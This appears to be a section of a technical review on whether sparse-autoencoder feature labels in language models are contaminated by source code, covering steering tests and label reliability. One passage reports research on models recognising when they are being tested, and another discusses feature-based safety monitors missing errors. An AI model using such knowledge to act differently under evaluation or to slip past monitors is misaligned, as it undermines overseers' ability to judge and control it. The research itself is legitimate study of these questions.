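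A few published lists cover psychological features. Templeton and colleagues show five passages each for "sadness" and "need or desire to be alone", from a dictionary of about a million features. None of the ten passages is code. Nine are dialogue, much of it apparently from film subtitles, and the other describes a picture of a crying face. The passages fit their labels, so the high domain share of dialogue is harmless. But the researchers chose them to represent each feature's top 20, so they provide no evidence about the weaker activation bands.

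### Features that are active almost everywhere

Some features must be active on code even though their labels have no connection to it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs, which have about 32,000 features in each of the model's 32 layers. They list six features that are active on more than 90% of all tokens. One of these, in layer 15, has a label about mentions of climate change but is active on 96.67% of tokens.

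If those tokens have the same mix of sources as SlimPajama, 5.2% of them come from GitHub. The climate feature is inactive on only 3.33% of tokens, so even if every inactive token came from GitHub, the feature would still be active on 36% of the GitHub text. Code is hardly the main problem, since the feature is also active on nearly everything else. These figures count any activation, however weak, so the feature might still activate much more strongly on passages about climate change than on other text.

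Another of the six, in layer 1, has a label about symbols and formatting in programming or markup languages, but it is active on 93.8% of tokens. GitHub and Stack Exchange together make up 8.5% of SlimPajama, so at least nine-tenths of the tokens that activate this feature come from other sources.

Ronge and colleagues also found features that reach their maximum only on the special marker that opens every text. A feature for "HTML or CSS structures and elements" reaches an activation of 244 there. If a labelling program ranked passages by their highest activation without excluding the marker, every passage would tie, and the program's choice of passages for the label would be more or less arbitrary.

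### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested a layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee". It was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin", so it seems to respond to the fragment "coff". They then gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote about a casket instead when they suppressed the feature with a steering coefficient of −20.

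The substitution is informative because it preserved the meaning. If the feature had represented funerals or burial, suppressing it should have affected "casket" as well. However, the intervention was strong. The researchers describe multiplying the feature's output by the coefficient and adding the result to the original output, so a coefficient of −1 would already ablate the feature, and −20 goes far beyond that.

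A "Morocco" feature in layer 18 had a similar fault and activated on "morsel" and "morals". In the same layer, a feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences activated on the word "exposure" in a sentence about photography. Suppressing it made the model describe camera settings without using the word.

Another coffee feature, in layer 18, behaved differently. It was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, so it was not just detecting a fragment of an English word. Amplifying it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Depth may partly explain the difference, because layer 29 is close to the output, where the model selects particular tokens. But layer 18 also contains the "Morocco" and "exposure" features, so depth is not the whole explanation.

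Another feature in layer 18 had almost the opposite fault. Its label was about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but it was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself. It became active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". It seems to respond to a word's context and ignore the word itself.

These results concern unreliable labels in general, and none of the examples is code. They suggest a way for code to contaminate a psychological feature, because programmers have borrowed many emotional and violent words. In the programming language Go, `panic` stops a program's normal execution, and on Unix systems `kill` sends a signal to a process. In a hypothetical case, a feature that responded to the word "panic" could easily be labeled "fear" based on excerpts from novels and forum posts, and then be active throughout a Go codebase. An easy check would be to test the feature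 on passages that express fear without using the word and on code that contains it.

The coffin case shows that the fault exists, but Ronge and colleagues present their findings as examples and did not try to estimate how common the fault is. They searched among roughly a million features and also found several that matched their labels well, including one for regret, mourning and sadness.

### Features that follow the format of a test

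Layout, like spelling, can mislead researchers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models recognise that someone is testing them. In a small pilot, they used an SAE for Gemma 3 1B to look for features that separate test prompts from ordinary requests ("deployment prompts"). Most of the features with the largest differences were related to formatting.

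They could check this because their prompts crossed purpose with format, much like the crossed passages in the audit. Both the test prompts and the deployment prompts included some that looked like a benchmark and some that looked casual. The table gives the average activation of three features that were more active on test prompts overall. Where it gives two figures, they are for two sets of deployment prompts.

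| Prompts | Feature 134 | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, test | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark format, deployment | 27.7 and 33.3 | 1.0 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 1.7 |
| Casual format, test | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Casual format, deployment | 37.1 and 44.1 | 46.6 and 13.8 | 1.1 and 1.0 |

Feature 547 does not reliably separate tests from deployment, although its averages over all prompts, 23.1 on tests and 15.9 on deployment, would suggest that it does. In the benchmark format, it is nearly inactive on both. In the casual format, it is slightly more active on one deployment set than on the tests, and nearly all of the overall gap comes from the other deployment set, where it averages 13.8. Nayan and colleagues conclude from individual tokens that the feature responds to question-and-answer scaffolding. That is a little hard to reconcile with its low averages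 on benchmark prompts, which presumably have plenty of such scaffolding.

Feature 15800 is the one the researchers regard as interpretable. The tokens most closely associated with its direction include "Statements" and words for "assertion" or "statement" in Hindi and Spanish. It separates tests from deployment clearly in the benchmark format but not at all in the casual format. "Statements in benchmark questions" is probably a more accurate label than one such as "evaluation", which would be too broad.

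Feature 134 is more active on tests in both formats, as a feature for testing should be. However, the gap is as small as 1.6 in one comparison, and casual deployment prompts activate the feature more than benchmark tests do. Without the spread of the individual activations, it is impossible to tell whether the pattern is more than noise.

The researchers call the pilot exploratory. It covers one SAE for a very small model and concerns prompt format, not source code. It also does not show that language models recognise only the format. The researchers trained a classifier on the internal vectors of Gemma 2 9B and tested it on a different set of questions. It still separated testing from deployment almost perfectly after they rewrote the prompts, with scores of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. The model may well represent the distinction even if no single SAE feature isolates it.

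### Code labels in a detector for machine-written text

In the cases so far, features labeled as concepts followed surface form. Conversely, features labeled as code can matter on a corpus of mostly ordinary prose. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors for machine-written text from SAE features. For the simplest version, they recorded each Gemma Scope feature's highest activation on a document, in four layers of Gemma 2 2B, and trained a linear classifier on these values. A language model labeled the features, and the ranking below includes only those whose labels scored above 0.85 for accuracy.

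They trained this detector on COLING, a collection of human and machine-written texts. Its listed domains include stories, student essays, news, Wikipedia, restaurant reviews and Reddit posts, but not source code. Even so, the two features that pushed hardest towards a verdict of "AI" had code labels:

| Feature | Label, shortened | Average push towards "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, 1157 | Brackets, braces and delimiters in code | +0.604 |
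| Layer 17, 941 | "Type" attribute of HTML input tags | +0.558 |
| Layer 13, 1449 | Headings for conclusions | +0.543 |
| Layer 22, 6940 | Software licences in source code headers | +0.522 |
| Layer 13, 16123 | Software development and documentation | +0.500 |

A push of 0.604 moves an evenly balanced verdict to about 65% "AI". Seven of the top 15 features have labels about code or software. But not all code features push towards "AI", since a feature for comment markers such as `/*` was among those that pushed most strongly towards "human".

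Dugan and colleagues list example tokens for the code features, such as `}`, `)` and `]` for the top feature and `type=` for the next, but not the surrounding passages, so it is unclear what kind of text activated them. A closing bracket could come from a program or from an aside in a student essay. The licence feature is easier to interpret, since its examples include "Apache 2.0" and "WITHOUT ANY WARRANTY", which rarely appear in essays. The labelling model also processed passages from COLING itself, so the collection probably contains some code despite its list of domains. Possible sources include programming questions on Reddit and off-topic output from language models.

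The top feature's label scored 0.863 for accuracy, but easy negative examples, such as prose without brackets, could explain the score. The researchers warn that their labels tend to be too broad. In an informal check, they turned some labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest matched text that did not activate the feature.

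Dugan and colleagues suspect that the detector relies on "domain shortcuts", and results from a second version support this. When they continued training the SAEs on COLING, the code labels disappeared from the top of the "AI" list, and the leading feature responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model". When the detector used only well-labelled features, its score on a separate test set rose from 0.88 with the original SAEs to 0.95 after the further training.

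Their detector for academic peer reviews provides a clearer example. A feature labeled "opening square bracket in list or string literals", which are ways of writing data inside a program, was active on 22,541 reviews written by a Llama model and on seven written by people. Peer reviews contain very little code, so the feature is probably responding to punctuation that the Llama reviews share, perhaps because someone stored them as lists. The feature is excellent for detecting AI text in this collection, but its activity is not evidence that the reviews discuss programming.

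### The case for abstraction

However, there is a serious argument that activity on both code and prose is often what a good feature should show. A model that has to predict programs, error reports and arguments about software would benefit from a single representation of "something is wrong with this code".

The best-tested example is the code-error feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They began with a short Python function that contained a variable misspelled as "rihgt". The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onward. It also responded to similar bugs in C and in Scheme, a language that looks very different from Python. It was inactive on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it is not a general typo detector. It also responds to more than typos in code, since it was active on division by zero and on invalid function inputs.

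When the researchers clamped the feature to a high value on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. With the same negative clamp and a prompt for a new line of code at the end, the model rewrote the code correctly, although this result depended on the exact wording. A feature for brackets or indentation would be unlikely to have effects that match this feature's label so closely in both directions.

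Six of the eight passages in the feature's published top activations contain an English word for failure or danger, as in a function called `thisFunctionCrashes` and a module called `notAValidPythonModule`. The list alone therefore leaves open whether the feature responds only to such words. The "rihgt" test shows that it doesn't, because the feature activated on a function that contained none.

Two security features respond to images as well as text, although Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text. One is active on vulnerabilities in code and on images of people bypassing security measures. The other is active on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Photographs have no semicolons or comment markers, so shared punctuation cannot explain why the same feature responds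 to both text and images. This is probably the best evidence that a feature active on code can represent something abstract.

Even striking examples don't show how much of a feature's activation comes from such material. Abstraction across programming languages may also be uncommon. The researchers found that features for Python syntax carried over to similar languages such as Java but not to distant ones such as Haskell, and at the time the code-error feature was their only concrete example of a feature that spanned many languages. Their dictionary also contained a feature for the word "vulnerability" in discussions of security, so the same dictionary can contain a feature for a concept and another for one of its words, with labels that are easy to confuse.

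### How much weak activations matter

The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that these labels describe only the strongest activations. Its main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The post's author estimated by eye from the published graph that less than 10% of the feature's activations are strong enough for the label to fit, and that a typical passage that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. The post also argues that the code-error feature is active on many things that are not errors and would raise too many false alarms as a safety monitor. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. The post gives no data for the code-error feature, so this part of the criticism is plausible but unproven.

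A commenter replied that strength matters, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Templeton and colleagues similarly observe that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They add that weak activations may have benign causes, such as the model's uncertainty about whether a concept is present, or a loose connection to the concept.

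The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose an invented code-error feature has 90% of its active tokens on irrelevant text, at 5% of its maximum, and the other 10% on real errors, at 60% of its maximum. The irrelevant share depends heavily on the weighting:

| Weighting | Calculation | Irrelevant share |
|---|---|---|
| Every active token counts equally | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) | 90% |
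| By activation | 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) | 43% |
| By squared activation | 0.9 × 0.05² / (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6²) | 6% |

Squared activation is the natural weight for reconstruction. If an SAE drops a feature with activation $f$, the rebuilt vector moves by a distance $f$, and the squared error rises by about $f^2$, as long as the existing error is unrelated to the feature's direction. This explains how weak activations can make up most of a feature's active tokens yet contribute very little to the rebuilt vectors.

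The 90% figure is the relevant one for a safety monitor that reacts to any activation. A threshold at half the maximum would remove every false alarm in this example, but only because the example contains no real errors with weak activations. Templeton and colleagues did not establish that their feature covers all errors in code, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of error. A monitor based on this feature alone could therefore be precise and still miss many errors.

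The commenter raised a related possibility, that a concept such as "code error" or "deception" might be spread across the weak activations of several features. As evidence against this, the commenter cited the experiment in which the model ignored a bug, and described it as ablation. But the researchers had clamped the feature to a large negative value, which is a much stronger intervention than setting it to zero and could override whatever the other features contribute. The experiment is good evidence that the feature's direction affects how the model treats errors, but it does not show that the model depends on this feature alone.

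### A test within code

The audit's crossed passages include code comments with and without the concept. Comparing just those two kinds can separate contamination from abstraction, because punctuation and layout are roughly the same on both sides. One useful measure is

$$A_{\text{code}} = P\big(a(s^+) > a(s^-)\big)$$

where $s^+$ is a random code passage that expresses the concept, $s^-$ is a random code passage that does not, and $a$ is the feature's highest activation on the passage. Ties count as half. A feature that responds to code of any kind would score about 0.5, and a feature that always ranks the right passages higher would score 1.

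Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passes a small but well-designed test of this kind. Templeton and colleagues found that it was active on a function called "bar" when the code defined "bar" to add numbers, but inactive when the code defined it to multiply them. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. The name and layout stayed nearly the same, so surface form is a poor explanation. The code-error feature passes a rougher version of the test, since it became active only at the misspelled variable. The "boolean" feature that Vasson and colleagues studied, however, failed when they made small edits to the code.

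The researchers found the security vulnerability feature by comparing code with other code. They trained a classifier on feature activations from a small set of secure and vulnerable examples. This is a sensible way to search, but the same examples cannot also confirm the result. With ten examples of each kind, a feature with random activations has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking all the vulnerable examples above the secure ones, so five or six features in a dictionary of about a million would do so by luck. The real number would be lower because most features are inactive on most code. Testing on new examples would expose these lucky features. It would not help if the vulnerable code also tended to be longer or in a different language, so it is better to use pairs that differ only in the vulnerability.

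A high $A_{\text{code}}$ does not rule out contamination. The merged feature from the 3-4-5 example scores a perfect 1 because uncertain comments (5) always activate it more strongly than bare code (3.2), yet bare code also activates it more strongly than uncertain prose (1.8). The test should therefore also include the ratio of the feature's average activation on code without the concept to its average activation on prose with the concept. This ratio should be close to zero for a feature that represents a concept shared by code and prose, but for the merged feature it is 3.2 / 1.8, or about 1.8.

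The merged feature could still be useful to someone who searches only code. With a threshold of 4, they would find every uncertain comment and no bare code, but the same threshold would return nothing on a forum.

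## Steering experiments: does amplifying a doubtful feature produce the labelled concept?

A threshold can keep bare code out of a search, but it does not help with steering, because steering adds the feature's whole direction, including any part that represents code as well as the concept.

### Steering along a merged direction

The merged feature from the 3-4-5 example has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so each unit of steering adds 0.6 of uncertainty and 0.8 of code. Five units turn a token with neither, (0, 0), into (3, 4), the vector for the comment "not sure why this works". The model might then continue as if it had just processed a code comment, even in the middle of a letter. On bare code, the same five units turn (0, 4) into (3, 8), which has twice the usual strength of code.

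Changing the strength of steering doesn't change the ratio between the two. Removing the code part of the direction first does. If $c$ is a vector of length one that points along the model's direction for code, the corrected direction is

$$d' = d - (d \cdot c)\,c$$

With $c = (0, 1)$, the dot product $d \cdot c$ is 0.8 and the corrected direction is $(0.6, 0)$. Adding five times this direction increases the uncertainty component by 3 and leaves the code component unchanged.

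Finding $c$ is difficult. A common method is to average the model's vectors over some code, average them over some prose, and subtract. Suppose 39% of the prose passages admit uncertainty, at strength 3, and none of the code does. The difference then points slightly away from uncertainty, along (−0.28, 0.96), and the formula gives a corrected direction of about (0.77, 0.22), which still has some of the code component. If instead the uncertain passages are all in the code sample, the estimate is (0.28, 0.96) and the corrected direction is (0.34, −0.10), which has lost over two-fifths of the uncertainty component and points slightly away from code. Both errors disappear if uncertainty is equally common in the two samples, as in the crossed passages of the audit.

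Using the direction of a code feature from the same SAE would be quicker, but that feature may be merged too. If it also pointed along (0.6, 0.8), the correction would leave nothing. Real code also differs from prose in many ways, so removing one direction probably leaves others behind. And if the model's directions for code and uncertainty are not perpendicular, removing code also removes some of the uncertainty.

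### Why the output can still look clean

This arithmetic describes vectors at one layer. Later layers transform them before the model produces text, and may preserve the uncertainty component but suppress the code component, perhaps because the rest of the prompt indicates prose. Amplifying a contaminated feature can therefore produce expressions of uncertainty without code. The feature would still be a poor detector of uncertainty, since it would activate just as strongly on bare code.

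Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the later layers matter by removing single features from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts each and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a feature always moves the vector at that layer along the same line, but the resulting changes in the output rarely agreed across contexts. Of the 10,632 features from three SAEs that were selected using a task about cities and their countries and had enough data to analyse, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. For features linked to tasks such as copying a word from the prompt, the figure was three out of 239. These results are a good reason to distrust a steering test that uses only a few prompts, although many of the features fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for, and adding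 a feature may not behave like removing one.

The gap between what activates a feature and what it causes is large enough for researchers to measure with two separate scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start from the "logit lens", which multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that a model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The 20 tokens with the highest scores form a list $L$. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most activating tokens, $T$, that are also in the list:

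$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token from $L$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

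A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate steering produced no mention of the word. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it at the right strength made the model write fluently about a girl's hair. In random samples of 100 features from each layer, high input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores were typical of late layers. Few features scored highly on both.

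Selecting features by output score makes steering work better. On AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2, Arad and colleagues used this method to raise the score of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Jørgensen and Hansen, who labelled features from human-tagged posts, also found that SAE steering worked much better than the AxBench paper had reported. In both studies, SAE steering was still less effective than asking for the concept in the prompt.

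The main limitation for a contaminated feature is that neither score uses the label. If the list $L$ for an "uncertainty" feature contains `#` and `//`, steering that fills the output with comment markers will get a high output score. Anyone who computes the score should also read the 20 tokens, which takes a minute.

### Labels based on effects

Another response is to label features by what they cause. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One gives the labelling model the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

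One study tested each label by steering the model with the labelled feature and, separately, with two random features, then asking a judging model which of the three sets of texts fitted the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels based on top activations, 56.5% with labels from the logit lens, and 54.9% with labels from the amplification method. Labels based on top activations were better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and combinations of the methods did best on both tests.

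One of their features shows why it is useful to examine both inputs and outputs. It was active on business text about competition and promoted the concept of war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. An uncertainty feature could have a similar split, activating on a lot of ordinary code but promoting only expressions of doubt.

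However, a contaminated feature could easily pass the steering test. If steering produced hesitant sentences interrupted by semicolons, the judge would still choose those texts over two sets about football and Portugal, for example. The test shows that the label fits the steered feature's output better than it fits random features' output, but it doesn't rule out other content in the steered output.

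Nor does good interpretability in general guarantee good steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well labels predicted activations and how well its features steered. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

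$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was 0.298. Assuming no ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active features per token. With about 520 active features per token, it was −0.22, which is not clearly different from zero.

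Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This improved steering by about half compared with selecting by output score, but the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance fell to about zero. They compared whole SAEs, so the result does not show that clearly labelled features within one SAE steer no better than the rest. Their selection method also ignores which tokens the model becomes more or less confident about, so a feature that made the model very confident of a closing bracket would rank highly.

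These studies are all about labels in general, and none of them reports results separately for code.

### A label that holds at only one strength

A feature that steers towards its label may do so only within a narrow range of strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that the usual check, which steers one feature at one strength, fills in one cell of a larger table. The rows are a single feature, several features together and random directions, and the columns are different strengths.

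Their main example is a feature in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers that began with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered the model while it answered questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. The vectors at that layer average about 1,577 in length, so a strength of 500 is roughly a third of that.

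| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers with philosophical vocabulary | 8.3% | 56.2% | 88.5% | 61.5% | 1.0% |
| Answers that a standard check flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Amplifying the disclaimer feature eliminated disclaimers, when it should have produced at least as many as before. At +500, the model often claimed to be deep in contemplation and pondered the nature of thought. Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred words. The label describes the text that normally activates the feature, but not the effect of amplifying it.

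The standard check in the last row flags very short answers, a word repeated six times in a row, or a long run of one character. It flagged no answers at +500. But the answers used less than half the usual variety of words, and only 12 of the 96 were reasonably varied and free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering, so most of the contemplative answers were partly broken.

The same effect was much cleaner in Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing a feature with a similar label at strength −200 on three introspective prompts reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%. Every steered answer used a collective "we", compared with 5.6% of unsteered answers. Word variety was 98% of normal. This is good evidence that one direction can have two coherent effects, but it doesn't show how often that happens. A screen of the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features flagged one more candidate,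 which the researchers rejected after reading its output.

One comparison feature, labelled for humans creating art, behaved as a simple control should. As its strength rose from −1000 to +500, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose steadily from 0% to 98.6%. For a second comparison feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", the share fell to 1.4% at +1000, but 88.9% of the answers at that strength were word loops or nonsense. On a graph of the feature's effect, this damage would have looked like a change of meaning.

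### Several features at once, and random directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered three Qwen features together: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Suppressing any one at −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three produced text laid out like a recipe but with made-up contents. It was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of quantities.

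A bigger push might be enough to explain this. The three directions add up to a vector of length 1.91, so −500 on all three is nearly as large a change as −1000 on one. The researchers therefore compared conditions that changed the length and angle of the model's vectors by about the same amount. They counted completions with placeholder codes:

| Condition | Completions with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
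| Three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features, −500 | 0 of 360 |

The particular combination of features evidently matters, at least in Qwen, because the other sets of three also did plenty of damage, but of different kinds. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features broke 20.8% of answers to ordinary tasks, and suppressing one feature by an equal amount broke 12.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Changes of the same size in random directions broke none. So the damage in Llama depends on using feature directions, but there is little sign that combining features adds anything beyond the size of the change.

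Steering in random directions also harms the output. In Qwen, it reduced the variety of words to 65% of normal, about the same as suppressing the philosophy feature. Without that comparison, someone could mistake the effect of any large change to the activations for the effect of a concept.

These experiments do not involve source code, but an automatic search for code could easily count their placeholder text, such as "Vc. 100+" and strings of capitals in brackets, as fragments of a program. Real code also repeats its keywords and brackets, so a model that switched to writing valid Python might fail a test of word variety. Someone has to read a sample of the output to tell code from nonsense.

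The researchers also measured how improbable the steered text was under the unsteered model. This was misleading, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a real change of style. Code in the middle of a letter would make the text more improbable, but so would a successful change of tone.

### When the judge names the wrong thing

Many steering studies rely on language models to judge the output. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) looked for features that produce particular emotions. They found candidates with the logit lens, had a language model rate how well each candidate's tokens fitted the emotion, and then steered with the candidates. Five language models each chose an emotion from a list for every steered text, and at least three had to agree.

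One Llama 3.1 8B feature promoted words such as "Comedy" and "comedian" and received the top rating of 10. But the panel classified two of its three steered texts as embarrassment, even though amusement was an option. Steering with a feature whose tokens were about beauty, also rated 10, produced text that tended towards awe. Another feature promoted vague words such as "atmospheric" and "impact" and was rated only 7, yet all three of its texts expressed awe. Three texts per feature is a tiny sample, and embarrassment is related to comedy, but these results still show that a convincing list of tokens can mislead about what steering will do.

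More worryingly, when the researchers steered with a randomly chosen feature, number 120,000, as a control, the panel labelled six of seven texts "confusion". The texts were incoherent, but the judges had no option for that. This mistake would be especially likely with the invented "admitting uncertainty" feature, because broken text can look like the work of a confused writer. If amplifying the feature scattered code fragments through a paragraph, a judge might count this as a success. The judge's options should therefore include "incoherent" and "contains code".

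In the same study, steering a Llama feature at a strength of 4.5 successfully made the model write fiction through physical detail instead of naming emotions, but from 7.5 upwards the output turned into academic prose with citations. The academic prose might come from a second component of the feature's direction, or it might be how this model breaks down under strong steering. Steering with a random direction of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but Presa and de Oliveira do not report this test for this feature.

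### Steering towards C#

In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) report the only result here that directly concerns code. They studied why models trained for programming tend to write Python, and whether an intervention could make them write Rust, C# or PHP instead. They steered a set of attention heads and other components rather than SAE features. For each component, they calculated the average difference between its activity on, say, C# and Python versions of the same function, then added a multiple of that difference while the model processed a Python prompt.

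In Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, they also checked control prompts that should contain no C# at all, such as a translation from English to French:

| Strength of steering towards C# | Correct language when the prompt calls for C# | Control prompts classified as C# | C# markers in control output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 126 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 128 |

On the control prompts, steering had no visible side effects at strength 2 but forced C# into every response at strength 4. The second column doesn't show this difference, because all three strengths do equally well there.

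It is less clear that steering at strength 2 achieved anything. Prompts that call for a language can score 100% without steering, as this model's did for Rust. In the main test, which used a Python prompt, steering this model towards C# never made a C# token the most likely next one at any strength tried. Steering may therefore have become harmful as its strength increased without ever having been useful. Elsewhere it was somewhat more successful, changing the most likely token to one from the target language in nine of 45 combinations of model, language and experimental setting.

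The researchers' list of C# tokens includes the semicolon and `int`, which occur in many languages. If they counted the same tokens in the control output, the result shows that steering introduced code, but not necessarily C#.

A merged feature could have an equally abrupt side effect. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that uncertainty appears in the output once its component reaches 1.2, but code appears only once its component reaches 3, because a prose prompt makes code less likely. At strength 2, the merged direction adds 1.2 of uncertainty and 1.6 of code, and the output is uncertain prose. At strength 4, it adds 2.4 and 3.2, and code appears as well. A steering result at one strength can therefore show only the labelled concept even when the direction has a larger code component.

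### A different score called "contamination"

Steering strengths are hard to compare between models. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) found that a strength of 5 was about right for GPT-2 but had no visible effect on Gemma 3 1B, where feature activations are roughly 160 times larger. Scaling the strength by the average size of a model's non-zero activations recovered at least 93% of the best improvement found by trial and error.

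Their paper also introduces a score called "contamination", which measures something different from contamination as defined here. They first score every feature by how much more active it is on a target subject, such as medicine, than on general text:

$$s_i = \frac{\max(\bar b_{\text{target},i} - \bar b_{\text{general},i},\; 0)}{\max_j\,(\bar b_{\text{target},j} - \bar b_{\text{general},j})}$$

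Here $\bar b$ is a feature's average activation on each set of texts. The score runs from 0 to 1, or is zero for all features if none prefers the target. Steering then adds $\alpha s_i$ to every feature's activation, which turns $z_{t,i}$ into $z'_{t,i}$ on token $t$. For an output of $T$ tokens and an SAE with $F$ features,

$$\text{Contamination} = \frac{1}{T F} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{F} z'_{t,i}\,(1 - s_i)$$

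This is the average activation in features that are only weakly related to the target. It describes a piece of steered output, whereas contamination in the sense used so far describes one feature and its label. A feature can be heavily contaminated in the earlier sense and still add nothing to this average. For example, if the merged uncertainty feature had the highest score, its $s_i$ would be 1 and its weight in the formula would be zero, however much of its activation came from bare code.

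Joshi and colleagues use the score to diagnose failed steering. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.332 on medicine when steering was too weak to have much effect and 0.301 when it worked. Gemma 2 2B scored 1.029 on law when excessive steering had ruined the output. GPT-2 scored 0.002 when steering succeeded. The gap between 0.332 and 0.301 is narrow, and a good value for one model would be bad for another, so the score is useful only alongside direct measures of the output. The researchers pair it with measures of subject matter and variety of wording.

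The formula also has an odd property. With the model's own activations held fixed, stronger steering can never reduce the score, because it raises it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} s_i (1 - s_i)$$

which is never negative. The drop from 0.332 to 0.301 must therefore come from changes in the generated text, which changed the activations in turn.

The researchers' method of selecting features could help with contamination by code if the general texts included code, but they used Wikipedia. The merged feature would have an average activation of 1.8 on a target set of uncertain forum posts and about zero on Wikipedia, a difference of 1.8. If half of the general texts were bare code, its average on them would be 1.6 and the difference would shrink to 0.2. The difference for a clean uncertainty feature would not shrink, so steering would rely on that feature much more than on the merged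 one.

### Controls for a feature that may be contaminated

A steering test for contamination has to measure the concept and the code separately. An invented set of results for the "admitting uncertainty" feature, with 100 completions of ordinary prose prompts in each condition, might look like this:

| Condition | Admit uncertainty | Contain code |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8 | 1 |
| Feature, strength 2 | 35 | 2 |
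| Feature, strength 4 | 61 | 14 |
| Random directions, strength 4 | 15 | 2 |
| Feature with its code part removed, strength 4 | 58 | 3 |

At strength 2, the feature looks fine. At strength 4, 14 completions contain code, with a 95% Wilson interval of 8.5% to 22%. For random directions, the interval is 0.6% to 7%, so the code is probably not just a result of strong steering. Completions of the same prompt, like copied code in the audit, provide less evidence than independent ones, so it is better to use many prompts with a few completions each.

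Steering strengths should range from no visible effect to obvious breakdown. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the range in between, where steering has a clear effect but the model can still resist it. Answers in this range tend to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so an average may describe very few of them. The share of completions containing code is therefore more informative than the average number of semicolons.

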